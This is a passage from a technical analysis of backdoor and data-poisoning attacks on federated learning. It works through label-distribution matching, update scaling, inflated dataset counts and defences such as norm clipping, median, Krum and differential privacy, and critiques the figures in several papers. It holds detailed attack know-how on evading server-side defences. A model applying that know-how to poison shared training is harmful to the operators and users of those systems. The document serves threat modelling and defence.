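Work on label inference by the server does not support these assumptions, because the backdoor attacker needs the label distribution of the whole population and an ordinary client never receives another client's parameters. In *Fed-Listing* (2026), for example, the server infers one client's label distribution from the parameters that client sends. *Whispers of Data* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also targets a single client, by simulating clients that resemble it, and reports that the attack works despite differential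 privacy.

### Building the matched dataset

Once the attacker has estimated the label distribution, it removes examples from classes it has too many of and adds examples to the others. Suppose a client holds 600 images in three classes, and the estimated distribution is 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Class | Images held | Target share | Target number | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 40% | 240 | remove 160 |
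| B | 150 | 30% | 180 | add 30 |
| C | 50 | 30% | 180 | add 130 |

The total stays at 600, so the client's weight in the average does not change. Liu, Hu and Shu also keep the dataset size constant in their experiments, which rules out a larger dataset as an explanation for the results.

The attacker has to expand class C from 50 images to 180. They can rotate, shift, shear or zoom the originals, take new images from a public dataset, or generate synthetic ones. Altered copies reduce the label term to zero but reduce the example term much less, because the 130 added images still show the same 50 objects. Liu, Hu and Shu acknowledge that near-identical copies can make the gradient estimate worse. They stop adding images once the gradient of the added images reaches a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the estimate.

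A client can't copy examples of a class it doesn't have, and clients would often lack some classes in the most uneven data used in the experiments. If label shares come from a Dirichlet distribution over ten classes with α = 0.1, a client with 600 images can expect fewer than one example of roughly half the classes. The attacker in the experiments avoids this problem because it also holds 1% of MNIST. That is about 600 images, as many as an average client has, and should cover all ten digits. Such a collection is easy to find for handwritten digits but might be very hard to find for a rare disease or a manufacturer's product defects.

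### What the experiments show

Liu, Hu and Shu divided MNIST among 100 clients, and the server picked ten of them per round. They used a balanced population and an imbalanced one, in which they kept between 50% and 100% of each class, and divided each population among the clients with α = 1 or α = 0.1. The attacker controlled 5%, 10% or 20% of the clients, and these clients trained on matched data whenever the server selected them.

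The malicious client injected its update in round 11, 16 or 21, and the model began to converge at about round 20. The trigger was a white square of 4 × 4 pixels, and the target label was 0. The malicious client made ten passes at a learning rate of 0.05, half the rate that honest clients used, and multiplied its update by ten. The table shows the attack success rate as a percentage, averaged over the ten rounds after the injection and over ten randomly chosen injecting clients.

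| Population | α | Injected in round | No helpful phase | 5% of clients help | 20% of clients help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 11 | 95.8 ± 1.8 | 94.1 ± 6.0 | 95.9 ± 2.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 21 | 95.3 ± 5.3 | 95.3 ± 4.2 | 95.7 ± 1.9 |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 11 | 52.9 ± 4.7 | 74.0 ± 23.0 | 80.6 ± 27.2 |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 21 | 68.4 ± 22.3 | 79.2 ± 19.7 | 77.1 ± 18.1 |
| Imbalanced | 1 | 11 | 15.5 ± 6.4 | 44.8 ± 25.6 | 66.1 ± 25.1 |
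| Imbalanced | 1 | 21 | 64.4 ± 13.8 | 73.4 ± 14.7 | 72.4 ± 16.5 |
| Imbalanced | 0.1 | 11 | 48.7 ± 41.5 | 67.1 ± 18.2 | 88.3 ± 10.1 |
| Imbalanced | 0.1 | 21 | 70.3 ± 1.9 | 73.4 ± 14.7 | 85.5 ± 8.3 |

The helpful phase made no difference in the balanced population with α = 1, where an ordinary injection already worked about 95% of the time. The largest gain came in the imbalanced population with α = 1, where the helpful phase raised the success rate of an injection in round 11 from 15% to between 45% and 66%.

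That contrast depends on an oddly low baseline. Removing up to half of some classes reduced the ordinary attack's success rate from 96% to 15%, yet the same attack reached 49% when the clients' data were also much more uneven. Five rounds later, it reached 58% in the setting where it had reached only 15%. The error ranges are wide, and three in the table extend beyond 100%. The widest, 48.7 ± 41.5, suggests that some injections succeeded almost completely while others largely failed. If the ranges are standard deviations, the choice of injecting clients alone cannot explain the gain in round 11, but the gains of eight or nine points in round 21 could easily be chance. The imbalanced rows for round 21 contain the same entry twice, 73.41 ± 14.73 before rounding, which is probably a copying error.

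Liu, Hu and Shu conclude that the gain increases with the share of clients that help. In round 11, success rose with each increase in that share, from 5% to 10% to 20%, in all four settings, but this pattern appeared in none of the eight comparisons for rounds 16 and 21. This could mean that help matters most early in training, when honest updates are largest.

Matching labels still doesn't easily explain the size of the early gains. An attacker with 5% of the clients contributes, on average, five of the 100 updates before round 11. If clients are equally large and take one step per round, replacing 5% of them with perfectly matched ones reduces the typical gap between the selected clients' labels and the population's by about 2.5%, and replacing 20% reduces it by about 11%. Matching may help more when clients take several steps, but a jump from 15% to 45% would need to be repeated with separately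 trained models before being used as the basis for a threat model.

The helpful phase had a clearer effect on ordinary accuracy. Models with matched clients improved faster in all four settings, although they ended at the same accuracy as models without them. In most cases, the injection also reduced accuracy less after a helpful phase.

The attack was also tested against two defences in the balanced setting with α = 1. Against FoolsGold, an injection in round 11 failed without help and reached 14%, 27% and 10% when 5%, 10% and 20% of clients helped. Against differential privacy, the attack worked almost as well as with no defence, but only the honest clients added noise to their updates. This test therefore shows what happens when a defence relies on software that the attacker has modified.

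### One injection, many turns

The attack is "single-shot" in that only one update carries the backdoor, but an attacker with 20 of the 100 clients sends an average of 40 updates in the 20 rounds before injecting it in round 21. A threat model should count these helpful updates separately from the poisoned one, since the attacker must control a selected client to send each of them.

An attacker who can participate so many times could inject the backdoor repeatedly. Liu, Hu and Shu suggest that only some of the compromised clients may be capable of a backdoor attack, while the rest act as accomplices. This is possible, but an accomplice has to alter its training data, and someone who can do that can usually add mislabelled trigger images too. The experiments compare the attack with a single injection and with the four injections of the distributed attack. They do not test whether 20 clients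 achieve more as accomplices than by poisoning every time the server selects them.

To estimate the population's labels, the attacker also needs the global model from before and after the same round, but a client normally receives the model only when the server selects it. In the simulation, one client waits 110 rounds on average before the server selects it twice in a row. Five clients that share the models they receive have two successive ones after about eight rounds. In the system that selects 1,000 of a million phones per round, a single phone would wait about a million rounds, and 100 phones sharing models would wait about 120.

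An attacker could compare models from more distant rounds, but the difference between them would combine the effects of several groups of clients and many more steps. Liu, Hu and Shu ran the estimate in every one of the first 30 rounds, so their accuracy results apply to an attacker who sees every model, as a hospital that takes part in each round would.

### The labels of the poisoned data

Liu, Hu and Shu match the population's label distribution in the helpful phase but not during injection. The malicious client then poisons 40 of the 128 images in each batch and labels them all 0. If the other 88 images are evenly split among the ten labels, about 38% of the batch is labeled 0, compared with 10% of a balanced population.

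*Curse or Redemption?* tests 25 label distributions for the malicious clients' data while leaving the honest clients' data unchanged. Attack success varied greatly between distributions. When the researchers also varied the number of attackers and the amount of poisoned data, they found no clear pattern, and concluded that the attackers' label distribution often mattered more than either.

They measured the distance between the attacker's distribution and the population's with the chi-squared statistic:

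χ² = Σ_c (O_c − E_c)²/E_c

where O_c is the share of class c in the attacker's data and E_c its share in the population. The client with 400, 150 and 50 images has a χ² of 0.34 from the 40/30/30 distribution, and resampling reduces it to zero. Attacks tended to work better at smaller distances.

In another experiment, the attackers built their datasets to match a false population distribution. The table shows the attack success rate.

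| Dataset | χ² = 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 91% | 45% | 33% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 84% | 33% | 23% | 18% |
| Sent140 (tweets) | 100% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Much of this could be because an attacker with few examples of a class can put the trigger on only those few, so the model may not learn to respond to the trigger on that class. The test measures success across all classes except the target, so an attacker who cares about only one class might lose much less from a poor match.

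The attackers in these experiments were strong in other ways. By default, half of the clients in each round were malicious, and half of those clients' data was poisoned. But the malicious clients used the same learning rate and number of passes as honest clients and did not scale their updates, so the results are more relevant to data poisoning than those of most backdoor experiments.

The researchers suggest that an operator could mislead attackers by announcing a false label distribution. This might work against someone who can only edit data and must rely on published figures, but an attacker who can read two successive global models could estimate the distribution from them.

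### When honest clients' labels are skewed

*Curse or Redemption?* reports that backdoors generally become less effective as clients' data become more uneven. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* reports the opposite for an attack called CollaPois. Both results can hold because the attackers behave differently.

In CollaPois, the attacker pools the data from its compromised clients and trains one backdoored model in advance. Each compromised client then sends an update that points from the current global model towards that model, multiplied by a random factor to make the updates look less alike. Honest clients with different labels send updates that point in widely different directions and partly cancel out, while the malicious updates all point the same way. An attacker that trains each client on its own skewed data lacks this advantage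 because its updates scatter too.

The paper gives a formula for the share of clients the attacker needs in one round:

(2 − σ² − μ²) / (a + b + 2 − σ² − μ²)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, in radians, of the angles between honest updates and the combined malicious update, and a and b are the limits of the random factor. With a = 0.9, b = 1 and σ = 0.3, an attack requires about 33% of the clients at an average angle of 57° and about 11% at 74°. Just above 79° the formula gives zero, although an attack needs at least one client. The formula shows the direction of the effect but is not suitable for setting the number of attackers in a threat model.

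The measured effect of skewed labels was small. With 1% of clients compromised, the backdoor's success rate was 83.33% at α = 0.01, 80.00% at α = 1 and 79.89% at α = 100. With one personalised training method, the rate rose slightly as the labels became more evenly distributed. The backdoor worked best on honest clients whose data resembled the attacker's, so the average rates don't show the differences between clients.

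CollaPois does not require the attacker to change any label distribution, since it exploits the differences between honest clients. But the attacker must write the compromised clients' updates directly, so it needs full control of those clients.

### Classes that erase or preserve a backdoor

An attacker who wants a backdoor to last may do better with a label distribution that differs from the population's. *Chameleon* (Dai and Li, 2023) found that the original class of the backdoored images and the target class have most of the influence on the backdoor's lifespan. If the attacker wants the model to classify certain cars as birds, ordinary car images tend to erase the backdoor because they look similar to the backdoored images but have a different label, while ordinary bird images tend to preserve it because they reinforce the target label.

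To test this, the researchers replaced the global model with a backdoored one and removed individual classes from the honest clients' later training data. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed cars and faded sooner when they removed birds. Removing any other class made little difference. An attacker cannot delete honest clients' data, but the result suggests that backdoors last longer when few honest clients have examples of the original class.

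The attacker controls how many poisoned and ordinary images it trains on. Dai and Li found that raising the poisoned share of each batch made the backdoor less accurate and shorter-lived. A model trained on few ordinary car images during the attack does not learn what distinguishes them from the mislabelled, poisoned ones, so later training on cars by honest participants conflicts with the backdoor.

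The Chameleon attack uses this finding in two stages. It first trains the part of the network that represents images, moving the poisoned cars away from ordinary cars and closer to birds. It then freezes that part and trains the final classifier. For cars in front of a striped wall, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for 1,106 rounds, compared with 283 for the best of three earlier methods. For cars with racing stripes, it stayed above 50% for 264 rounds, compared with 70. These attacks had one malicious client in each of 230 consecutive rounds, so the results are weak evidence of how long a backdoor from a single injection would last.

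When clients' data are very uneven, an attacker may have few examples of the two important classes. In that case, Dai and Li assume that the attacker can collect a small additional dataset. With this dataset, Chameleon lasted 393 rounds at α = 0.2 on a test with 100 image classes, compared with 214 for Neurotoxin. At α = 0.5 the gap was smaller, with Chameleon lasting 261 rounds and Neurotoxin 230.

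An attacker can add ordinary cars and birds just by editing its dataset, and the official software will train on them, but the two-stage training requires modified software. Cars and birds make up only 20% of the images in a balanced ten-class dataset, so the mix that best preserves a backdoor might differ considerably from the population's. Neither Dai and Li nor Liu, Hu and Shu compare the two choices directly.

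### Keeping the classes balanced

*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) studies clients that keep adapting a model to new, unlabelled data while using it. In its threat model, the attackers' label distributions "must remain balanced to evade anomaly detection", and one version of the attack steers the model towards confident wrong predictions spread evenly across the classes.

The server does not see any client's labels, so it could notice an imbalance only through the update. It can do so when it receives individual updates, because it can infer which classes a client trained on from the weights into each output. Balanced data can also stand out if honest clients mostly hold one or two classes each and one client has equal numbers of examples from all ten. However, that client's update may lie close to the average and so look harmless to many detectors.

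Keeping the label distribution balanced can also conflict with the attack. Suppose a client has 60 images of each digit and relabels all its 7s as 1s. It now has 120 images labelled 1 and none labelled 7. To restore the balance, it would have to add correctly labelled 7s, which would train the model to classify 7s correctly and so work against the attack. A backdoor with an artificial trigger avoids this conflict because the model can learn to classify 7s with the trigger as 1s while still classifying other 7s correctly.

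Iftee and colleagues assume that the attacker takes part in only some rounds, but their attacker also predicts other clients' updates from a stored series of recent global models. This raises the same difficulty as the label estimate, because a client that is often absent will have gaps in the series. Their threat model has one malicious client, while their main experiments have five out of ten. Each malicious client poisoned half of its batch. In one configuration, honest clients' accuracy fell from 81.19% to 77.95% on a ten-class test and from 68.13% to 55.15% on a 100-class test.

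### Claiming more examples

Under weighted averaging, a client can also gain influence by overstating its number of examples. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes two ways to do this. A client with a normal amount of data can claim to have far more, or a client with very little can claim a normal amount. The paper tests only the second because an unusually large number would attract attention.

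The experiment had 20 clients that all took part in every round. Honest clients had 2,500 images each, while attackers had 100 but claimed to have 2,500. With accurate counts, four attackers would together have received about 1% of the total weight, but with the false counts they received 20%. With eight attackers, accuracy fell by about 20% under two defences that discard unusual updates. The attackers' images were correctly labelled, so the damage came from giving too much weight to models trained on very little data.

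In *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of one client reporting three times its true number of examples. Among ten equal clients, this raises its weight from 10% to 25%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.58 to 3.79 percentage points, depending on the training method. They propose estimating the true number from each client's update. Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, start from the same problem of weighting clients by the data they hold when some may be malicious.

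To declare a false number of examples, an attacker normally has to alter the client software or its message to the server. But an attacker who can only edit data may get the same weight by storing copies. If a client has 100 examples and saves each one nine times, official software that counts files will correctly report 900. It will also train on all 900, taking nine times as many steps per pass. A server limit on dataset size would restrict both methods, but checking that the client runs the official software would stop only the false declaration.

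### Synthetic examples

An attacker who lacks examples of a class may be able to generate them. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv et al., 2026) trains a generative model on a small number of the malicious client's images. The model produces new images that look like one class but carry another's label, so the attacker does not have to relabel them by hand. The tests cover steel surfaces, power-line equipment and material textures, where public images are scarcer than for handwritten digits.

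The attack is presented as data poisoning, and with its default scaling factor of 1, the official software could do the local training. The threat model is broader because it also lets the attacker scale its updates and access the training procedure. In the experiments, 40% of the 20 clients were malicious and poisoned continuously from round 50 to round 200. In a network of 20 factories, such an attacker would need to control eight or get poisoned images into those eight factories' data.

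In the poisoned rounds, malicious clients trained only on poisoned images. These images apparently all had the same label, because the attack has one source class and one target class, so their label distribution was as far from matched as possible. The study shows that an attacker can generate convincing mislabelled images from limited data, but it does not test whether synthetic images can fill the gaps in a matched dataset. A generator trained on 50 images may also reproduce their peculiarities, leaving much of the example term unchanged.

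### Data editing or modified software

The phrase "the attacker can adjust its label distribution" covers actions that require very different access.

| Action | Access required |
|---|---|
| Remove, copy or alter examples to reach a chosen mix | local data |
| Relabel examples or add synthetic ones | local data |
| Store duplicates to gain weight | local data, if the server weights by size |
| Estimate the population's labels | the global model before and after a round |
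| Declare a false number of examples | modified software or messages |
| Put all the poisoned examples in the last batch | modified software, if the official version shuffles the data |
| Train in two stages, as in Chameleon | modified software |
| Send updates towards a prepared model, as in CollaPois | modified software or messages |

*Curse or Redemption?* found that poisoning only a client's final batch worked about as well as poisoning the last five, with 80% less poisoned data. This attack requires control over the order in which the client uses its examples. Editing the data is usually not enough, because training software commonly shuffles the examples.

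The attack by Liu, Hu and Shu needs all three kinds of access. Its helpful phase requires the global models and control of the data, but the official software can do the training. The final injection requires modified software because it uses its own learning rate and a scaled update. An attacker without the models could attempt the helpful phase if it knew the population's label distribution from another source, such as published disease statistics or the frequency of letters in a language. For a balanced benchmark like MNIST, it could assume that every class is equally common.

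## What server-side limits take away from the attacker

A threat model has to state the server's rules as well as the attacker's powers, because an attack's effect depends on how the server uses each update it receives. An attacker who multiplies an update by 100 can replace the global model if the server takes a plain average, but gains almost nothing from the multiplication if the server first scales down any update above a size limit.

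### Limiting the length of an update

A server that uses norm clipping sets a limit, τ, on the length of an update. The length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the parameters, written ‖Δ‖. The server leaves shorter updates as they are and shrinks longer ones to the limit:

clip(Δ) = Δ · min(1, τ/‖Δ‖)

The server then averages the updates as usual. Suppose nine honest clients each send an update of length 1. The attacker's update has length 2, and the attacker may multiply it by 100 before sending. The table shows how far the attacker moves the mean of the ten updates.

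| | Attacker does not scale | Attacker scales by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.2 | 20 |
| Limit of 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the limit, the scaled update moves the model by 0.1 instead of 20, which is less than an unscaled update would move it without a limit. Scaling by 10 or 1,000 would also move the model by 0.1, so the attacker no longer benefits from knowing the server's settings.

When the server clips updates, the attacker's success depends mainly on how often the attacker takes part. If installing the backdoor requires moving the model by 2 and each clipped update moves it by 0.1, the attacker would need 20 updates in the same direction, even if honest training undid none of that movement. An attacker with ten of 100 clients could send them in about 20 rounds if the server selects ten clients per round. In the system that selects 1,000 of a million phones per round, each clipped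 update moves the model by 0.001, so the attacker would need 2,000 updates. An attacker with 100 phones would take about 20,000 rounds to send them.

Clipping also limits what the attacker gains from a higher learning rate or more local steps, since both usually make the update longer. Clipping does not change the update's direction, which depends on the training examples, their labels and the training objective. An attacker can also adapt to the limit. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the clipping threshold τ and sends updates of exactly that length.

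A fixed limit on update length becomes less strict as training progresses because honest updates shrink. When honest updates have a length of 0.2, a limit of 1 lets the attacker send an update five times as long. A lower limit would leave the attacker less room but slow honest learning in the early rounds.

If the server weights updates by dataset size, it has to limit the weights as well as clip the updates. Even with a clipped update, an attacker that claims to hold half of all the examples would move the model by 0.5 instead of 0.1. Dao and colleagues use unweighted averaging in their benchmark to remove this incentive to exaggerate dataset size.

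### Replacing the average

Other defences change how the server combines the updates:

- The **median** takes the middle value for each parameter separately.
- The **trimmed mean**, as described in *Find a Scapegoat* (2025), removes a fixed number of the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest.
- **Krum** selects the one update that lies closest to its neighbours and discards all the others. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several such updates.
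- **FoolsGold** gives less weight to clients whose updates point in similar directions, on the assumption that an attacker's clients resemble one another more than honest clients do.
- **Robust learning rate (RLR)** looks at whether clients want to raise or lower each parameter, and reverses the server's step where too few agree.

A single weight shows how the median and trimmed mean work. Suppose nine honest clients with different data propose changes of −0.4, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The attacker wants a change of 0.3 and sends either 0.3 or 30. The trimmed mean here drops the lowest and highest values.

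| Rule | Honest clients only | Attacker sends 0.3 | Attacker sends 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.11 | 0.13 | 3.10 |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Under the median and trimmed mean, an enormous value has little more effect than an ordinary one, and the result stays within the range of the honest values. But the attacker still shifts the result slightly in its own direction, and could do so again in later rounds. The value 0.3 lies well within the honest range, so the server has no reason to remove it. That range widens as the honest clients' data differ more.

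### One scaled injection

Dao and colleagues tested single-shot attacks with model replacement against each rule. The table shows the attack success rate for an ordinary fixed trigger, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack window.

| Server rule | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4% | 87.6% |
| Norm clipping | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| RLR | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 0.5% |
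| RFA (a kind of median) | 23.3% | 0.5% |
| Median | 49.8% | 0.7% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 0.6% |
| FoolsGold | 100.0% | 100.0% |

These figures come from the July 2025 version of the benchmark. Norm clipping, RLR and the trimmed mean almost completely stopped the attack on both datasets. FoolsGold did not stop it at all, which makes sense because it looks for similar updates and sets no limit on their length.

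The attacker in the table holds 10% of all clients, and according to the description all of them attack in the same round, so the table does not describe an attacker with one compromised phone. The Krum result on CIFAR-10 also suggests that several updates were malicious, since a single update scaled by 100 would lie far from all the others and Krum would not select it. Dao and colleagues explain that Krum selects the scaled updates because they lie close to one another. But the attackers in this benchmark train on different data, so their updates would differ, and scaling multiplies the distances between them by 100. A simpler explanation is that most of the ten selected clients were malicious. If so, Krum, and probably the median, would do much better against a single attacker than the table suggests.

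The attack window lasts 300 rounds, so if the injection came early, a success rate of 0.0% in the last 30 rounds could mean that the backdoor never took hold or that it had faded by then. An operator who cares about the rounds just after an attack would also need the peak success rate.

### Repeated updates of ordinary size

Limits on update size and outliers help much less when the attacker does not scale its updates. In the multi-shot tests by Dao and colleagues, described earlier, the attacker's clients sent unscaled updates whenever the server selected them. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack, for an ordinary trigger and for two attacks that optimise the trigger, A3FL and IBA. It also gives the peak success rate and lifespan of the ordinary trigger's backdoor.

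| Server rule | Ordinary trigger | Peak | Lifespan (rounds) | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 | 96.9% | 100.0% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 59.4% | 127 | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Median | 59.5% | 90.9% | 6 | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 94.6% | 20 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 99.6% | 30 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 20.2% | 0 | 31.9% | 100.0% |
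| RLR | 11.3% | 100.0% | 97 | 64.5% | 60.8% |

Clipping reduced the ordinary trigger's success rate by only nine percentage points, though it halved the backdoor's lifespan. On the handwritten characters, it did not reduce the success rate (66.9%, compared with 65.2% under plain averaging). The attackers' updates were probably small enough that clipping changed them little.

Attacks with optimised triggers had success rates of 90% or more on CIFAR-10 despite clipping, partly because such triggers can fool an unpoisoned model, as IBA's did. No rule for combining updates can prevent that part of the attack.

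The ordinary trigger worked better under the trimmed mean and FoolsGold than under plain averaging, but its backdoor faded much sooner. In the benchmark, a higher server learning rate also makes the backdoor more effective but quicker to fade. Dao and colleagues set this rate to 0.1 only for the defences that use one, so different rates may explain some of the gap between the aggregation rules.

Under RLR, the attack's average success rate was 11.3%, but the backdoor reached 100% at some point and stayed above 50% for 97 rounds after the attack ended, so one average is not enough to judge a defense. Krum allowed the lowest success rate for the ordinary trigger, with a peak of 20.2%. On the handwritten characters, however, it failed against edge-case attacks, which use rare inputs as triggers. These succeeded 96.5% of the time, compared with 91.6% under plain averaging.

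A server can also try to detect and discard malicious updates. Dao and colleagues found that detectors performed very differently on the two datasets. Against the ordinary trigger, DeepSight caught 10.4% of malicious updates on CIFAR-10 and 93.7% on the handwritten characters. Multi-Krum, used as a detector, caught 83.0% and 26.3% respectively, although they told the server how many malicious updates to expect in each round. In rounds with no attacker, BackdoorIndicator had a false positive rate of 99.1% on the handwritten characters.

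The attackers in these tests do not know which rule the server uses, so they cannot adapt to it. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tests its proposed defence against a much stronger attacker, who knows the rule and every other client's update. It concludes that no earlier defence has withstood all attacks, including adaptive ones. Testing against such a strong attacker is useful for finding a defence's limits, but one compromised phone would not know the rule or the other clients' updates.

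### What the rules cost

Operators must also consider how much a rule harms the model when nobody attacks. The table compares attack-free accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, from Shejwalkar and colleagues, and on handwritten characters, from Dao and colleagues.

| Server rule | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% | 74.8% |
| Norm clipping | 86.6% | 73.3% |
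| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | 70.8% |
| Median | 84.2% | 54.1% |
| Krum | 46.9% | 68.2% |
| RLR | not tested | 27.9% |
| FoolsGold | not tested | 10.2% |

Krum loses accuracy because it uses only one client's update. RLR almost entirely stopped the ordinary trigger on the handwritten characters, but the model was right only 28% of the time, which few operators would accept.

Krum also compares every pair of updates. With 5,000 clients in a round, it makes about 12.5 million comparisons, whereas clipping only computes the lengths of 5,000 updates. The difference hardly matters in small simulations. With 30 clients, Dao and colleagues measured 0.44 seconds per round for Krum and 0.40 for clipping.

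Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that clipping is enough to protect real cross-device systems from untargeted attacks. When at most 0.1% of clients poisoned their data or 0.01% poisoned their updates, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point under clipping, the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients poisoning their updates, accuracy fell by less than five points under clipping and not at all under the other two rules. Those results do not extend to backdoors, which can succeed without lowering accuracy.

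### Limits on data and time

A limit on dataset size restricts attackers who can change only their data. The official software takes more training steps on a larger dataset, so a client with many mislabelled examples sends a larger and more harmful update. That update also counts for more if the server weights updates by dataset size.

Suppose nine honest clients hold 50 examples each and an attacker holds 5,000. With batches of 50 and five passes over the data, each honest client takes five steps and the attacker takes 500. The attacker's update also receives 92% of the weight. If the software uses at most 100 examples per client, the attacker takes ten steps and receives 18% of the weight.

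Shejwalkar and colleagues call a limit on the size of each client's dataset a highly effective defence against untargeted data poisoning. They consider up to 100 times the average size realistic for an attacker, because a phone cannot process more in a short round. Their evidence for the limit is less clear than their conclusion. In one test on handwritten characters, damage was negligible even at 1,000 times the average with up to 1% of clients compromised. In another test, at about the same multiple, accuracy fell by about five points with only 0.1% compromised. They also suggest a minimum dataset size, although the amount of data honest clients held had no clear overall effect in their tests. When honest clients had more data, some attacks on CIFAR-10 did less damage under clipping, but the damage from attacks on the handwritten characters did not change under any of the robust rules.

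A client under a size limit can still poison every example it is allowed to use. When Dao and colleagues allowed at most 500 examples per client, the ordinary trigger still succeeded 58.2% of the time under plain averaging. The limit also has to run in the client's software because the server cannot see the data, so an attacker who has modified that software can train on as many examples as it likes. The server can still cap the example count it accepts when calculating weights.

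In the ICLR 2026 version of their benchmark, Dao and colleagues report that most backdoor attacks need so much training time and computation that a server could stop them with a time limit. Such a limit mainly affects attacks that optimise triggers or use elaborate training objectives, since only relabelling a few images adds no work for the client.

### Clipping with added noise

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one participant's data can change the result only slightly. In federated learning, the usual method is to clip each update and add random noise:

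wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (1/m) [ Σₖ clip(Δₖ) + noise ]

Here m is the number of clients in the round. The noise averages zero, and its typical size on each parameter is a multiple of the clipping limit τ. A larger multiple gives stronger privacy but a less accurate model. Clipping cancels the attacker's scaling, and the noise can mask the small changes that remain.

The protection depends on who clips the updates and adds the noise. If the server does both, the attacker cannot avoid either step. In local differential privacy, each client adds noise before sending its update, and an attacker with modified software can skip this step.

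In the test by Liu, Hu and Shu described earlier, only the honest clients added noise, and the attack worked about as well as it did without a defence. They suggest that the noise made the honest updates less useful and so gave the backdoored update more influence.

Their settings make this plausible. They used a privacy parameter ε of 50, a very weak guarantee, since lower values mean stronger privacy. Even so, if they scaled the noise to the clipping limit in the usual way, their formula gives noise of about 0.1 times that limit on each parameter. In a model with only 10,000 parameters, the noise added to one update would be about ten times as long as the longest permitted update.

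The paper does not specify whether the attacker's update, scaled by ten, had to meet the clipping limit. The high success rate suggests that it did not have to, because clipping would have undone the scaling. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the attack would perform against a server that clips every update itself.

### When the server sees only the sum

Secure aggregation and similar cryptographic protocols hide each client's update from the server, as Shi, Ji and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems*. But the median, trimmed mean, Krum, FoolsGold and most detectors need the individual updates. Dao and colleagues assume the server has access to them, so their results for these defences do not apply to a system with ordinary secure aggregation.

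The server could still clip the sum, but this is much weaker than clipping each update. Suppose again that an attacker sends an update of length 200 and nine honest clients each send one of length 1, all in the same direction, at right angles to the attacker's. The mean has a length of about 20, almost all of it from the attacker. If the server shortens the mean to 1, the attacker still moves the model by almost 1, while the honest clients' contribution falls from 0.9 to 0.045. Clipping each update to length 1 before averaging would have limited the attacker's contribution to 0.1.

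Secure aggregation still allows individual updates to be clipped, because each client's official software can clip its update before encrypting it. This is enough to limit an attacker who can change only the data. An attacker who has modified the software could skip the clipping, unless the device has to prove which program it is running or the server requires the cryptographic range proofs that Sun and colleagues discussed. A threat model that combines secure aggregation with unlimited scaling therefore assumes that the operator uses none of these measures.

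### What platforms offer

Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 platforms for running or simulating federated learning, nine from industry and five from universities. The table shows how many list each feature.

| Feature | Platforms out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 12 |
| Secure aggregation | 7 |
| Robust aggregation, such as Krum | 3 |

Of the 14 frameworks in the survey, only IBM FL, Alibaba's FedScope and Flower have robust aggregation. According to the survey, eight of the 14 are suitable for real deployments, and only two of those eight, IBM FL and FedScope, list a robust rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2022 that averaging was the only aggregation rule used in practice.

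The counts may understate how many platforms can limit the length of updates, because differential privacy usually includes clipping and the survey lists it under privacy, not security. Some methods clip whole updates on the server, which restricts an attacker. Others clip the gradient of each example during local training, and modified software can skip that step. The survey records which features a platform offers, but an operator may leave them switched off.

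Chen and colleagues use the survey to argue that practical attackers would not scale their updates. They say researchers have often justified scaling by assuming secure aggregation, yet more than half of the industrial platforms do not offer it. Five of the nine do lack it, but three of those five list homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation, which can also hide individual updates. The other two, from Google and Microsoft, are simulators.

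A server that can see individual updates can stop a scaled one only if it checks them, and most of the platforms list no defence that does this. A stronger argument is Chen and colleagues' finding that scaling can noticeably reduce the model's ordinary accuracy, which an operator might notice without inspecting updates.

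## What an attacker without insider access can do

Attacks on federated learning require very different kinds of access, from editing the photographs on one's own phone to holding a job at the company that runs the server. A position inside that company, inside the organisation that makes the client software or inside a participating institution counts as insider access. Of the five attackers below, the first three are outsiders:

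- A **user who edits data** changes the examples on their own device and leaves the official software alone.
- The **owner of a modified client** runs altered software, and so also controls the training and the update.
- A **holder of many clients** runs modified software on many devices, or runs fake clients that exist only as software.
- An **insider at an institution** works for a participant, such as one of ten hospitals that train a model together.
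- An **insider at the operator** works for the company that runs the server, and may be able to change the client software too.

| | User who edits data | Owner of one modified client | Holder of many clients | Insider at an institution | Insider at the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take part once | yes, after a wait | yes, after a wait | yes, soon | yes, often in every round | yes |
| Choose the round | no | no, but can skip rounds | only with very many clients | yes, if everyone takes part in every round | yes |
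| Set the learning rate | no | yes | yes | only with access to the training software | yes |
| Scale the update | no | yes, up to any limit the server enforces | yes, up to any limit the server enforces | only with access to the training software | yes |
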